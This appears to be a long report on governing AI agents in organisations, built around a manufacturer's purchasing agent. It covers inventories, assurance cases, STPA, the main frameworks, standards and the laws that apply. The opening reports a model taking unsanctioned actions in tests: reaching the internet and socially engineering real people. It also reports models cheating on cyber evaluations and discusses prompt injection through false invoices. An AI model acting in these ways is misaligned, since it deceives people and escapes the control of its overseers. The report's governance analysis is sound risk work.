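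Anthropic's first search covered about 141,000 transcripts in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It found three incidents across six runs, or about one run in 23,500. The rate for Mythos 5 in the institute's test was almost 5,000 times as high. Most of that gap is probably due to differences in what each organisation counted, since Anthropic's total covered several models and many different tests, some of which may have given the model no reason to try to reach the internet. Nobody has even a rough estimate of the equivalent total for ordinary companies.

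Voluntary accounts can also be wrong at first. In July, Anthropic described its incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude's reasoning repeatedly referred to the internet as a simulation. After a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that this reasoning was biased and that the company should not have made such strong claims about what the model believed. Its first search had also missed a set of transcripts. A second search covered about 481 million transcripts and found no further incidents of similar severity. Anthropic deserves credit for the corrections, but anyone who read only the July account would have put too much weight on the network error and too little on the model. Anthropic has agreed to an independent investigation by METR, and UK AISI is also giving METR access to its transcripts.

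Hindsight makes missing controls look more obvious than they were. On 21 July 2026, four days before the first unsanctioned action, UK AISI published a finding that models cheated in all of its cyber capability evaluations. Breaking the rules of a test is very different from inventing people to deceive a stranger, and the institute says it had never previously seen social engineering aimed at real people, so the finding may look like a clearer warning now than it did then. A fair investigation would ask what else looked equally worrying that week, and how many of those concerns led to no incident.

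## How an organisation decides whether to run an agent

Tests can help a company estimate the losses an agent might cause, but the company has to decide how much loss to accept. Suppose the purchasing agent's tests imply an average loss to fraud of $245 a month, with a small chance of losing $50,000 at once. A manufacturer with $10 million in the bank might accept that risk in return for faster purchasing, while one that struggles to pay wages should probably refuse. The company has to settle in advance who makes the choice.

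An approval also loses most of its value once the system has changed. The Australian Signals Directorate's procurement scenario went wrong partly for this reason. An approval therefore needs an expiry date and a person responsible for renewing it. If nobody renews it, the agent should lose its authority.

Dykstra (2026) argues in *Accountable partial understanding* that agents need far more paperwork than employees because employees are already accountable. An employee who signs off a payment can be questioned and disciplined, but nobody is responsible for an agent's approval unless the organisation has assigned that responsibility. Employees often say when they are unsure, whereas current models sound about equally confident whether or not they have good grounds. Agents also produce work faster than meetings and audits can handle.

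### From inventory to withdrawal

A company can divide the decision into eight steps:

| Step | Input | Output | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inventory | Accounts, software licences and network logs | A list of every agent with its tools | The list omits agents that came inside other software |
| Named owner | The inventory and the organisation chart | One person who answers for the agent and can stop it | The owner leaves, or lacks the power to stop it |
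| Risk rating | The agent's tasks, data, tools and independence | A level that sets how much checking it needs | People rate an ordinary day instead of a bad one |
| Permission review | The task and the access it needs | A list of permissions with end dates | The company does it once, at launch |
| Release decision | Test results, the rating and the residual risk | A signed yes or no, with limits and an expiry date | A passed test becomes an automatic yes |
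| Change control | Notice of a new model, tool, instruction or use | A decision to continue, retest or suspend | Someone classes a large change as small |
| Exceptions | A request to break a rule, with a reason | A temporary permission with extra checks | The exception becomes permanent |
| Withdrawal | An incident, an expired approval or a finished task | Revoked keys, saved records and someone to do the work | The agent stops but its keys still work |

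People need a reason to keep an inventory of agents accurate. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise organisations to compare the inventory regularly with the agents actually running, and to deny access to any agent that is not on it. An employee who wants a new agent to work then has to register it. Agents that vendors add to existing software are harder to detect. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), describes how the drug company MSD handles them. By default, MSD confines such agents to the vendor's own product, so an unnoticed agent cannot reach the company's other systems.

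Several people can share the work of looking after an agent, as long as one of them is accountable for the result. At PwC Singapore, which uses three agents to draft sections of internal reports, a "use case owner" is accountable for responsible use. A risk team advises on controls, engineers watch for model changes, and specialists approve each draft. Naming a separate owner for each agent can leave nobody accountable for what the agents do together. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance describes a case in which several agents approve payments together, and after an error nobody can tell which agent or design choice caused it. If the manufacturer splits its purchasing agent into three, it needs one owner for the whole process from quote to payment.

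For the risk rating, IMDA separates what makes a failure worse from what makes it more likely. Access to sensitive data, permission to change records and irreversible actions increase the harm. Independence, complicated tasks and exposure to outside systems increase the likelihood. Dayos, a company that automates office work, scored each type of internal IT request by severity, reversibility and whether a person could realistically review it:

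| Share of requests | Examples | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | Act once the user confirms, with regular audits of a sample |
| 30% | Failed connections between systems | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix for an engineer to approve |
| 10% | Security changes, live software releases | Nothing |

This uses people's time sensibly, but it has two weaknesses. The first is that Dayos treats every action in the largest group as reversible, but while the company can withdraw access that the agent granted by mistake, it cannot undo what someone read in the meantime. The second weakness is that the agent judges the urgency and complexity of each request, so a security change that looks like a routine access request could end up in the automated group. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners advise that designers or operators, never the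 agent, should decide when an action needs human approval. The manufacturer could follow this advice by having the finance system sort payments by amount and account.

Permissions are easier to keep current when they expire automatically. Terminal 3, a Hong Kong data company, uses an agent to run its monthly payroll. Before each run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that lists the employee records the agent may use and caps the amount it may transfer at total base salaries plus a margin. Special hardware blocks anything outside those terms. Each credential covers one payroll cycle, so if the director forgets to issue a new one, the payroll stops instead of running under an old permission.

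The release decision should draw on how the agent worked as well as what it achieved. Qi and colleagues recommend basing release on the success rate of attacks and on measures such as broken constraints and the completeness of the agent's records. A purchasing agent that renewed every test contract correctly but left gaps in its logs should not go live. IMDA leaves the final judgment about residual risk to the organisation and gives no threshold. The manufacturer's head of purchasing may own the agent but gains most from a quick launch, so the finance director should accept the loss.

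IMDA lists four kinds of event that should start a review: technical changes such as a model update, new business uses, worse performance and new legal requirements. It suggests a light review for minor changes such as "prompt refinements", and a full one for a new model or more autonomy. Treating prompt refinements as minor is risky, because a light review could miss the removal of an important protection, such as the short instruction that stopped most attacks on one model in Reflection's tests. A safer rule would classify each change by the security claims that depend on what changed.

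Exceptions need to be controlled as carefully as permissions. Suppose a steel shortage leads the manufacturer to let the agent pay one supplier up to $20,000 for two weeks. The finance system should restore the old limit on a fixed date, because the people who asked for the exception will have no reason to remember it. When one agent delegates authority to another, the six agencies recommend expiry timers and a record of who granted what, and the same controls work for exceptions.

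An agent is harder to withdraw if it has replaced the people who knew the job. IMDA warns that employees may lose the skill to carry out critical processes by hand. For example, a manufacturer whose last experienced buyer retired a year ago may keep a faulty agent running because it has no other way to buy steel. To keep withdrawal possible, the company could have buyers handle a few renewals each month without the agent, though this takes some time.

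Requiring all eight steps for every small agent would be excessive, and employees would find ways around them. MSD sorts agents into five levels of independence. Agents at the lowest level go through a light process, while those at the highest must be reviewed by MSD's system architects and must run under software that enforces policy.

### An assurance case for the purchasing agent

An assurance case gives the finance director something more precise to sign than a general approval. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) divides such cases into claims, arguments and evidence. The manufacturer's top claim might be:

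*For the next six months, with the current model and tools, the company will lose less than $20,000 in any month through payments that the agent makes without a person's approval.*

The $20,000 is the finance director's choice. The claim says nothing about leaked prices or bad contracts, which would need claims of their own. Four subclaims support it:

| Subclaim | Evidence | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|
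| Money goes only to accounts in the supplier register | The finance system refused every forbidden test payment, and the agent cannot edit the register | All payments pass through the finance system |
| No supplier gets $5,000 or more in a week without approval | The system held both halves of a split $9,000 test invoice | Each supplier appears in the register only once |
| The finance team blocks a supplier by the end of the week after its first false invoice | Staff caught the false invoices that the company planted | Every purchase leaves a delivery record |
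| No more than two suppliers send false invoices in the same month | The company's fraud records for the past ten years | The past is a fair guide to the next six months |

A dishonest supplier can collect payments for at most two weeks, from the week of its first false invoice through the week the finance team blocks it. At under $5,000 a week, it can collect under $10,000 in total. Two such suppliers in a month would cost the company under $20,000.

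This argument does not rely on the model's resistance to prompt injection. Better resistance should reduce the average loss, but the argument is designed to hold even if the model acts on every false invoice it reads. The company can check most of the evidence by inspecting ordinary software and watching its own staff.

The subclaim about two suppliers is the weakest, because the fraud records come from a time when buyers read the invoices. Criminals who learn that an agent now pays the invoices may try more often, and several could use the same trick in one month. Repairs and consulting leave no delivery record to check an invoice against. A faulty agent might also overpay 50 honest suppliers in a day, and the case assumes that they would return the money. Dykstra recommends keeping a register of such unknowns. The manufacturer could give each one an owner and a date. For example, the head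 of purchasing might have to report by March on how to check invoices for repairs.

Suppose the developer updates the payment tool. The old version sent each payment to the finance system separately, under the supplier's name, but the new one groups the day's payments into a batch and files them under a batch number. The finance system still checks each account and holds any single payment of $5,000 or more, but it can no longer add up what each supplier has received that week.

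The split-invoice test no longer supports the subclaim about the weekly limit, because it covered only the old tool. A dishonest supplier could collect $49,000 by billing $4,900 on each of ten working days before the finance team blocked it. The top claim therefore fails too, although the evidence about registered accounts and false invoices is still good. The company should return the agent to drafting payments, repair the weekly total and repeat the one test. Without the case, it would have to retest everything or hope that the update did not matter.

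Dykstra objects that assurance cases assume a stable system and stable evidence, which agents rarely offer. He proposes measuring "invalidation latency", the delay between a change and someone marking the affected evidence as out of date. In this example, the company could lose $4,900 to each dishonest supplier if the delay is one working day, and $49,000 if it is ten. Recording which tool version produced each piece of evidence shortens the delay, because software can then flag the evidence as soon as the version changes.

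*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* links claims to live measurements. This helps only if the measurements still work after an update. For example, if an update stopped a dashboard from detecting suppliers over the weekly limit, the dashboard would show zero, which looks like perfect compliance.

Another weakness of assurance cases, which software cannot fix, is that the people who write them usually want the agent to run. A tidy table can make a decision they have already made look as though it followed from the evidence. The manufacturer should ask someone with no stake in the launch to look for a way of losing $20,000 that the table omits.

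### Looking for unsafe interactions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such omissions. Engineers developed it for systems such as aircraft, where an accident can happen even when every part works as designed. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend it for agents, along with a version for security and a related method for investigating incidents.

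*Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains the basic model, in which controllers send control actions to a process and receive feedback about its state. In the manufacturer's case, the controllers are the agent, the finance system and the finance team, and the process is the movement of money. The analysis starts with a loss, such as money paid to a fraudster. It then identifies hazards, which are states of the system that lead to the loss under bad enough conditions, and the control actions that could produce those states. Each of these unsafe actions yields a constraint that the system must enforce.

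Analysts ask in what four ways a control action could be unsafe. For the action "pay this invoice", the answers might be:

| How the action is unsafe | Example | Constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody takes it when it is needed | The agent leaves a steel bill unpaid, and deliveries stop | The finance system warns a buyer five days before a bill is due |
| Someone takes it when it does harm | The agent pays for brackets that the warehouse has sent back | The finance system checks for returns just before paying |
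| It comes too early, too late or out of order | The agent pays a new account before the finance team has phoned the supplier | New accounts stay frozen until someone records the call |
| It stops too soon or goes on too long | Monthly payments continue after the contract ends | Repeat payments end on the contract's last day |

The payment to a new account shows what the method adds. An employee receives a convincing letter and enters a supplier's new bank details in the register, as the rules allow. The finance team plans to phone the supplier that afternoon, but before anyone calls, the agent finds an invoice due and requests payment. The finance system confirms that the account is in the register, and the money goes to a fraudster. The agent, the register and the finance system all worked as designed, so testing them separately would find no fault. The problem was a lack of feedback, because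 the register had no way to show whether anyone had checked the new account.

In *Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents*, Doshi, Hong and colleagues (2026) adapt STPA to agents with tools. They list the people an agent affects, what each of them values and how the agent could damage it, then turn the losses worth preventing into rules software can enforce. Their example is a calendar agent that resolves clashes. A user books treatment for a sexually transmitted disease at the time of a meeting. The agent moves the meeting and emails the user's colleagues, giving the appointment as the reason. Reading the calendar and sending email are each harmless alone, and no attacker is involved.

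Doshi and colleagues sort the resulting rules into four kinds: flows the software always blocks, steps it requires, flows it allows without asking, and cases a user must confirm. The manufacturer could block payments to frozen accounts, require an entry in the contract record after each payment, allow small payments that match a delivery, and ask a person about the rest. The researchers tested their approach on a formal model of the calendar agent. An automated search of every sequence up to a set length found leaks only when the rules were absent. The researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules in a working agent.

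STPA takes a lot of skilled work and gives no probabilities, so a finance director cannot use it to estimate whether a hazard will occur once a year or once a century. It also finds only the hazards that analysts think of. AI models can speed it up, but *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) points out that a tool built on a model can itself fail in ways that affect safety. The paper applies STPA to such a tool and identifies hazards such as an unlogged model call and a report issued with unresolved errors. A small manufacturer would probably get most of the benefit by analysing only the actions that move money or change bank details.

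### What the main frameworks ask for

The three best-known frameworks are all voluntary, but they differ in purpose. The six agencies' guidance of May 2026 mainly covers security controls for agents. Singapore's framework covers how a company should make decisions, assign responsibility and supervise agents. The country's digital ministry, MDDI, announced it in January in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), and IMDA revised it in May after comments from more than 60 companies. NIST's AI Risk Management Framework dates from January 2023, before agents were common, and applies to all kinds of AI systems. It groups the work under four headings: govern, map, measure and manage.

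| Subject | Six agencies | Singapore | NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Low-risk, non-sensitive tasks | Any use whose residual risk the organisation accepts | Any use within the organisation's own risk tolerance |
| Inventory | Registers of agents and outside components | A central catalogue of agents' identities and permissions | An inventory of AI systems |
| Responsibility | A policy that defines legal accountability and risk ownership | Separate duties for leaders, product teams, security teams and users | Documented roles, with executives responsible for risk decisions |
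| Human approval | Before high-impact actions | Before high-stakes, irreversible or unusual actions, with audits of the approvers | Documented processes for human oversight |
| Change | Continuous evaluation to widen or cut autonomy | Listed triggers, with stricter review for larger changes | Planned monitoring and periodic review |
| Withdrawal | Rollback and automatic limits after unexpected behaviour | Ways to take agents offline and remove old identities | Procedures for safe decommissioning |

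Singapore's framework is the most useful starting point for the manufacturer because it includes risk factors and worked examples. The agencies' guidance is more detailed about keys, logs and isolation. NIST's framework would help most in a company that already uses it for other AI systems and wants to apply the same rules to its agents.

The frameworks agree on most points but would lead to different decisions about this agent. Under Singapore's approach, the finance director could accept the $20,000 limit and let the agent pay, whereas the agencies would probably object. None of the three frameworks includes the $20,000 figure or a method for choosing it.

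### Whether agents need a framework of their own

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want organisations to manage agents within the cybersecurity frameworks they already have. They reason that AI systems run on ordinary software, hardware and networks, and so face many of the same threats as other IT systems. Gekker and colleagues write that traditional security measures and governance frameworks "may no longer suffice" for agents. The experts they consulted ranked a risk-management framework for agents tenth in importance among AI security priorities and fourth in cost-effectiveness.

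NIST's January 2026 inquiry provides the best evidence of what the field thinks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports wide agreement that agents present new threats and that security concerns hold back adoption. Respondents also widely agreed that basic cybersecurity principles still apply but need adapting. They asked the government for practical guidance, shared information and standards.

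Wallsten and Oh Lam (2026) read more than 80 of the responses and report in *Securing AI Agent Systems* that the most common request was to extend existing frameworks. Amazon, Microsoft and several trade associations made this request. Many of the same organisations also insist that agents are different. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the technology association TechNet asked for alignment with existing frameworks, while BSA, a software industry group, described four threats unique to agents.

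The people who answer such an inquiry are not a representative sample, and many have something to sell. A large company that already complies with NIST's existing rules saves money if NIST only extends them instead of creating a new framework. Supporters of a new framework have interests too. Gekker and colleagues disclose that one of them co-founded a company that makes oversight tools for agents, and a new framework could help sell those tools. Because of this, they had independent reviewers check for bias.

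Hardly anyone wants to discard the old frameworks or apply them unchanged, so it is more useful to ask which parts fit. According to NIST's *CAISI Issues Request for Information About Securing AI Agent Systems*, some of the risks, such as weak authentication and memory faults, are the same as for other software. The manufacturer can protect the agent's keys, back up the contract database and separate its networks under the rules it already follows.

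Other parts of existing governance fit agents badly. Anthropic and Microsoft told NIST that official definitions of a security incident do not suit cases where an authorised agent causes harm. If the purchasing agent uses its own valid key to pay a false invoice, nobody has broken in, so a company that records only break-ins would miss it. IMDA points out that identity checks usually assume one person behind each account, but an agent may act for several employees with different permissions. Even the six agencies concede that governance designed for people does not always work for agents.

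On this evidence, extending the existing framework is the better choice for most companies. A separate one would mean a second inventory, a second set of owners and arguments about which rules apply when someone steals a key that an agent was using. The manufacturer could keep its current security policy and add a few rules for agents: a wider definition of an incident, a record of which employee each action was taken for, and an approval that lapses when the model or a tool changes. The case for a new framework is stronger for a developer whose agents might attack the systems they run on, because ordinary security policies don't account for a company's own software trying to escape its controls.

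### Low-risk tasks and actual use

The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk tasks, but many were already using them for riskier work when the advice was published. The agencies write in their introduction that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence, and support "mission-critical capabilities".

The company accounts in Singapore's framework are similar. Terminal 3 uses an agent to run a payroll. OCBC, a Singapore bank, uses agents to draft memos on the sources of private clients' wealth, and MSD uses them for clinical trial documents. Stability Solutions, which builds record-keeping technology, runs 26 agents around the clock and gives its internal ones access to as much company information as possible. The companies supplied these accounts and had no reason to report failures, so the accounts don't show how common such uses are or how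 well they work. Reid and colleagues found more caution in the same year.

Part of the conflict depends on whether "low-risk" describes a task before or after controls. Payroll is sensitive, but Terminal 3's agent sees reference codes instead of salaries and bank account numbers, and it cannot exceed the transfer limit. OCBC's agents handle sensitive documents but make no decisions, because people check every memo. Both might count as low-risk if judged after controls. The agencies' wording refers to the task, which suggests that they would object. But they also recommend human approval for "high stakes actions", which would be of little use if agents did only low-risk work. Most plausibly, they want low-risk tasks to be the default but expect dangerous actions to come up anyway.

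There are good reasons for a strict default. Tests cannot rule out an attack that nobody has tried, some losses are permanent, and a company that starts with small tasks can learn while its mistakes are small. But if few organisations can follow the rule, it may stop influencing any of them. Taken literally, it would stop the purchasing agent from reading rival quotes, since these are confidential. A manufacturer that dismissed the advice as unrealistic might then ignore the agencies' more practical recommendations on permissions and logs. The advice also doesn't compare agents with people. Fraudsters deceive human buyers too, and an agent with firm payment limits could lose less than a tired employee without them.

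A reasonable compromise is to follow the advice by default and require a written justification, a loss limit and an end date for any exception. For the purchasing agent, the head of purchasing should have to explain why it needs to make payments before the finance director accepts a possible loss of $20,000 a month. The agencies suggest that organisations consider simpler solutions for repetitive work, and IMDA notes that fixed software suits some tasks better than an agent. A conventional program can pay an invoice that matches an order and a delivery, and no one can persuade it to do anything else. The agent could still read the quotes, compare the offers and draft the contracts.

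## Standards, laws and liability across organisations

A finance director can accept a risk to the company's own money, but not to anyone else's. If the purchasing agent sends Harlow Steel's confidential price to a competitor, Harlow may lose a customer while the manufacturer loses nothing. Governance within one organisation is therefore not enough, because the organisation has less reason to prevent harm that falls on others. Some failures also arise between agents from different organisations, none of which controls the whole system.

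### Why one organisation's rules are not enough

Suppose a filter for outgoing emails costs $1,000 a month and prevents $2,400 of harm a month on average. Of that harm, $400 would fall on the manufacturer and $2,000 on its suppliers. The filter is worth its cost to the group as a whole, but a manufacturer that bought it would be $600 a month worse off. A company that bears a share s of the harm gains from a control only when:

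s × harm prevented > cost of the control

The manufacturer's share here is one-sixth, and it would have to exceed about 42% before the filter paid for itself. Contracts, fines and liability can raise that share. Reputation can too, but only if Harlow finds out where the leak came from.

Sometimes the company running an agent gains from the harm the agent causes. For example, a seller would earn more at its customers' expense if its pricing agent learned to keep prices high. Reid and colleagues discuss agents that learn to do this without any instruction to collude. They cite a study of German petrol stations, where margins in markets with two or three competitors rose by roughly 36% after the stations adopted pricing algorithms. Those algorithms were not language models and had no direct way to communicate.

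Failures between organisations can occur even when every company wants to prevent them. Imagine that a steel supplier cuts its price slightly and 500 buyers' agents each move a 10-tonne order to it the same morning. The supplier now has orders for 5,000 tonnes and raises its price, so the agents all move to the next supplier. Each agent has made a sensible purchase, and no buyer would find a fault in its own logs. Reid and colleagues compare such feedback loops to the "flash crash" of 2010, in which algorithmic trading contributed to a temporary fall of about $1 trillion in US share values.

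### Three settings for the purchasing agent

Reid and colleagues at Australia's Gradient Institute sort deployments by the rules that all the interacting agents share. Under singular governance, one organisation runs every agent. Under federated governance, several organisations run their own agents but share a set of rules. In open environments, no authority covers all the agents.

If the manufacturer splits the purchasing work among its own quote, contract and payment agents, it starts with singular governance. It can read all their logs, test the agents together and switch them all off. Reid and colleagues warn that companies may wrongly assume they have singular governance. The manufacturer no longer has it if Harlow Steel starts answering emails with an agent.

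Now suppose the manufacturer joins an online steel market in which buyers' and suppliers' agents negotiate under common rules. In a similar arrangement, Walmart already uses agents from the software company Pactum to negotiate with its suppliers within set limits, although people still negotiate on the suppliers' side.

In the steel market, the manufacturer can no longer inspect or test every agent. The agents may also use the same term differently. If one agent uses "delivery date" for the day the steel leaves Harlow's factory and the other uses it for the day the steel arrives, a form with fixed fields will not reveal the misunderstanding.

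The manufacturer also loses the power to undo a deal by itself. Reid and colleagues give the example of a company that authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, realises that it meant $10,000 and lowers the limit. The negotiation takes several days and the agent checks its authority only at the start, so it agrees to a price above the new limit. Inside one company, someone could cancel the order, but here the seller has a deal, and the buyer's practical remedy is the marketplace's dispute process. A cooling-off period would restore some of the buyer's control.

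Finally, if the agent finds a new supplier in a public directory on the open web, it may not know which company is behind the supplier's agent, or whether five apparent suppliers are really one. On Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, security researchers traced more than 1.5 million agents to about 17,000 people.

A seller's good record is weak evidence in this setting, because one seller can create many identities that recommend each other. Agents are also poor at spotting deception. In a benchmark based on the party game Werewolf, agents playing the deceivers won 70% of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players.

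| Control | Manufacturer's own agents | Steel market | Open web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping a harmful agent | The manufacturer can stop any of them | The market can suspend a member's agent | The manufacturer can stop only its own |
| Reversing an action | Often possible from saved records | By agreement or through the dispute process | Only if the other side cooperates or a court can reach it |
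| Knowing who is responsible | The company's own records | The market's checks on its members | Often impossible |
| Reconstructing events | Complete logs, if the company keeps them | Possible if members combine their logs | Usually only the manufacturer's half |
| Testing the whole system | Possible | Possible if members test together | Only with simulated counterparties |

Companies can choose whether to move from one setting to the next. The manufacturer could let the agent collect offers from the open web but place orders only with members of the steel market. It would miss a few bargains but keep most of its protection. Reid and colleagues advise companies that enter open environments to assume that any counterparty may be hostile, however cooperative it seems.

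### What shared arrangements would supply

An agent's identity is useful to outsiders only if they can trace it to a person or company that can be held responsible for the agent. Harlow's system should be able to check that an order came from the manufacturer's purchasing agent, not from another agent using the manufacturer's name. The identity should also show when several agents belong to the same company, so that a fraudster can't pose as five suppliers.

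According to Reid and colleagues, Mastercard launched a service in Australia in January 2026 that lets the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank recognise when an agent, rather than the cardholder, made a purchase. Outside such closed networks, technical standards for digital credentials exist, but no widely trusted organisation issues credentials to agents.

The closest precedent is Let's Encrypt, which made secure web connections nearly universal by issuing free certificates automatically. Agents would be harder to cover because someone must also be able to cancel a credential and tell everyone who might rely on it. Short-lived credentials reduce this problem but are awkward for agents that run for months.

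The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that agents need detailed information from identity systems that are still maturing. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that US agencies have no unified system for establishing an agent's identity.

Verifying an agent's identity does not show what it is authorised to do. Harlow may be certain that it is dealing with the manufacturer's agent without knowing whether that agent may spend $20,000. A credential for delegated authority would state who granted the authority, what it covers and when it ends. Harlow's agent could check the credential again just before the deal closes, which would have revealed the lowered limit in the server example. Both agents could also send a structured summary of the terms, so a person or program could notice a disagreement before either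 side commits.

Common logs would let investigators follow an order from one company to another. Each company can keep a cryptographically signed record of its own agents' actions, and a shared identity system can link these records, so the companies don't need a single database. A signature proves that a company committed to a particular record and makes later changes detectable, but it doesn't prove that the record was true when the company signed it.

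If companies shared information about incidents and vulnerabilities, they could learn from each other's losses. They have little incentive to do so, because a company that reports a failure risks embarrassment while its competitors get most of the benefit. The experts Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked better sharing of incident and threat information as the second most important AI security priority, after a national deterrence strategy.

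Companies can often share warnings without sharing customers' data. In a 2025 trial led by the payments network Swift, 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customer records. Members of the steel market could likewise exchange the wording of fraudulent emails and the accounts named in them without disclosing prices.

An outside auditor can check claims that a counterparty cannot test, such as Harlow's claim that its agent keeps each buyer's prices separate. The same experts ranked protocols for auditing AI companies and systems seventh. Three authors work for Irregular, which sells such assessments, and they disclose that the company could profit from the recommendation. Separate audits of Harlow and the manufacturer would miss a failure that appears only when their agents interact, so a market would also need joint tests.

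Someone has to run these arrangements. A market operator can require its members to take part, but nobody can require participation on the open web. Reid and colleagues add that an operator that halted a harmful process running across several platforms might not have legal protection for the interruption it caused.

### NIST's unfinished standards for agents

NIST is working on some of these gaps through a programme for agent standards that it launched in February 2026. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three parts: helping industry develop voluntary standards, working with the builders of open protocols that let agents communicate, and funding or conducting research on identity and security testing. Security is only one purpose of the initiative, which also aims to encourage the adoption of agents and strengthen US dominance in the technology.

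The identity project is at an early stage. In February, NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence asked for comments on *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a concept paper about applying existing identity standards to agents. Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a description of a conference session, puts the number of formal responses at more than 600. NIST has since published a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, but NIST's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* still describes a "potential" project to demonstrate how the standards would work. ("SI" stands for super intelligence, the term US agencies have had to use in place of "AI" since an executive order of 29 September.)

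According to a NIST blog post based on those comments, many of the identity problems with agents have existed in ordinary systems for decades. Companies can therefore fix some of these problems, such as shared passwords and permanent keys, without waiting for a new standard. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the series in October.

NIST is also planning control overlays, which adapt its catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, to particular kinds of system. With an overlay for agents, the manufacturer could see which controls matter most and how to apply them. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* lists single agents and groups of agents as two of five proposed uses. The only outline in the paper is for predictive AI, such as software that forecasts demand. NIST has not yet published an overlay for agents, so no company can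 claim that its agent meets one.

Finished standards would still be voluntary, but they would gain force if a law, an insurer or a customer's contract referred to them. If Harlow traded only with agents that carried a certain kind of credential, the manufacturer would have to adopt it or buy its steel elsewhere.

### Which laws reach whom

Several binding laws apply to AI or to software more generally. They cover different organisations, and few were written to address AI agents that make purchases.

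| Law | Whom it mainly covers | Main demands | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models; developers and deployers of high-risk systems | Documentation for models, with risk assessment, attack tests and incident reports for the most powerful; logs, human oversight and risk management for high-risk systems | Models: August 2025. Listed high-risk uses: 2 December 2027. High-risk AI in regulated products: 2 August 2028 |
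| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Makers, importers and sellers of connected hardware and software | Secure design, security updates and reports of exploited vulnerabilities | Reporting: 11 September 2026. Most other duties: 11 December 2027 |
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makers of defective products, including software, and some importers and sellers | Compensation for injured people without proof of fault | Products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 |
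| California SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally expensive models | Transparency reports, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protection; published safety frameworks from the largest | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | Published safety frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Large frontier developers | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | Start of 2027 |

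The table lists the AI Act's revised dates for high-risk systems. In 2026, the EU postponed the original dates of August 2026 and August 2027. A company should check the current official text before planning around any date in the table.

The three state laws target frontier developers, the companies that train the most powerful models. California's law applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and places its heaviest duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. It covers catastrophes, defined as incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, so a $4,900 payment to a fraudster is far outside its scope.

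New York and Illinois add stronger checks on the same companies. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) reports that New York has opened registration for developers and can fine them up to $1 million for a first violation. According to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster, Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers.

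The software firm that built the purchasing agent is probably not a frontier developer. It may have bought access to another company's model, in which case the state laws do not apply to it. Under the AI Act, the model's developer must give the firm documentation about what the model can and cannot do. If people in the EU deal with the agent, the firm must design it to tell them they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious.

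The manufacturer has even fewer duties, because purchasing is not on the AI Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes hiring, credit scoring and parts of critical infrastructure. If the manufacturer gave the agent a high-risk job, such as ranking job applicants, the Act could treat the manufacturer as the provider of a high-risk system, with most of the duties of a developer. A company that only deploys a high-risk system built by someone else has fewer duties than a provider, including following the instructions, assigning competent people to oversee the system and keeping its logs for at least six months.

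The Cyber Resilience Act is more relevant to everyday attacks. If the developer sells the agent as software in the EU and learns that criminals are exploiting a vulnerability in it, the developer must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours. The manufacturer has no such duty if it only uses the product, but it benefits from the security updates. A service that runs entirely on the developer's servers may fall outside the Act, although the Act covers remote processing that a product needs to work. The rules for an agent could therefore depend on how the developer delivers it.

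The Product Liability Directive would not help the manufacturer recover money sent to a fraudster. Only people, not companies, can claim under it, and it covers only injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. An employee might have a claim if a defective agent deleted their family photographs. The European Commission proposed a separate law in 2022 to make fault-based claims about AI easier, but withdrew it in 2025.

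The resulting duties are uneven. A frontier developer has to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, while a company that connects a model to its bank account may have no AI-specific duties. There is a reasonable case for this arrangement, because a flaw in one frontier model can affect thousands of deployers, and ordinary contract, fraud and data protection law already applies to the manufacturer. But those laws work best between parties who know each other. They do less for a stranger whose systems an unidentified agent has damaged, which is Parnes's concern.

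### Who pays for a false invoice

Suppose a fraudster bills the manufacturer $4,900 for brackets that nobody delivered, and the purchasing agent pays. The fraudster owes the money back but has probably moved it already. The bank can usually treat the payment as the manufacturer's own order, because it came through the agreed channel with valid credentials. The manufacturer therefore bears the loss unless it can show that someone else should share it.

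An organisation can't shift the blame to its AI agent, because the agent has no assets and legal liability falls on a person or company that bears obligations. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a Canadian tribunal held an airline responsible for wrong advice from its chatbot and rejected the idea that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions.

Four parties might share the loss:

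| Party | Why the loss might fall on it | Evidence against it | Evidence in its defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The agent failed to do what the contract promised, or the developer hid a known flaw | The contract, the model version, earlier test results and a run that reproduces the payment | A clear warning to customers, or proof that the manufacturer removed a protection |
| Tool supplier | Its invoice-matching tool confirmed a delivery that never happened | A signed record of what the tool received and returned | Proof that it reported correctly on false warehouse data |
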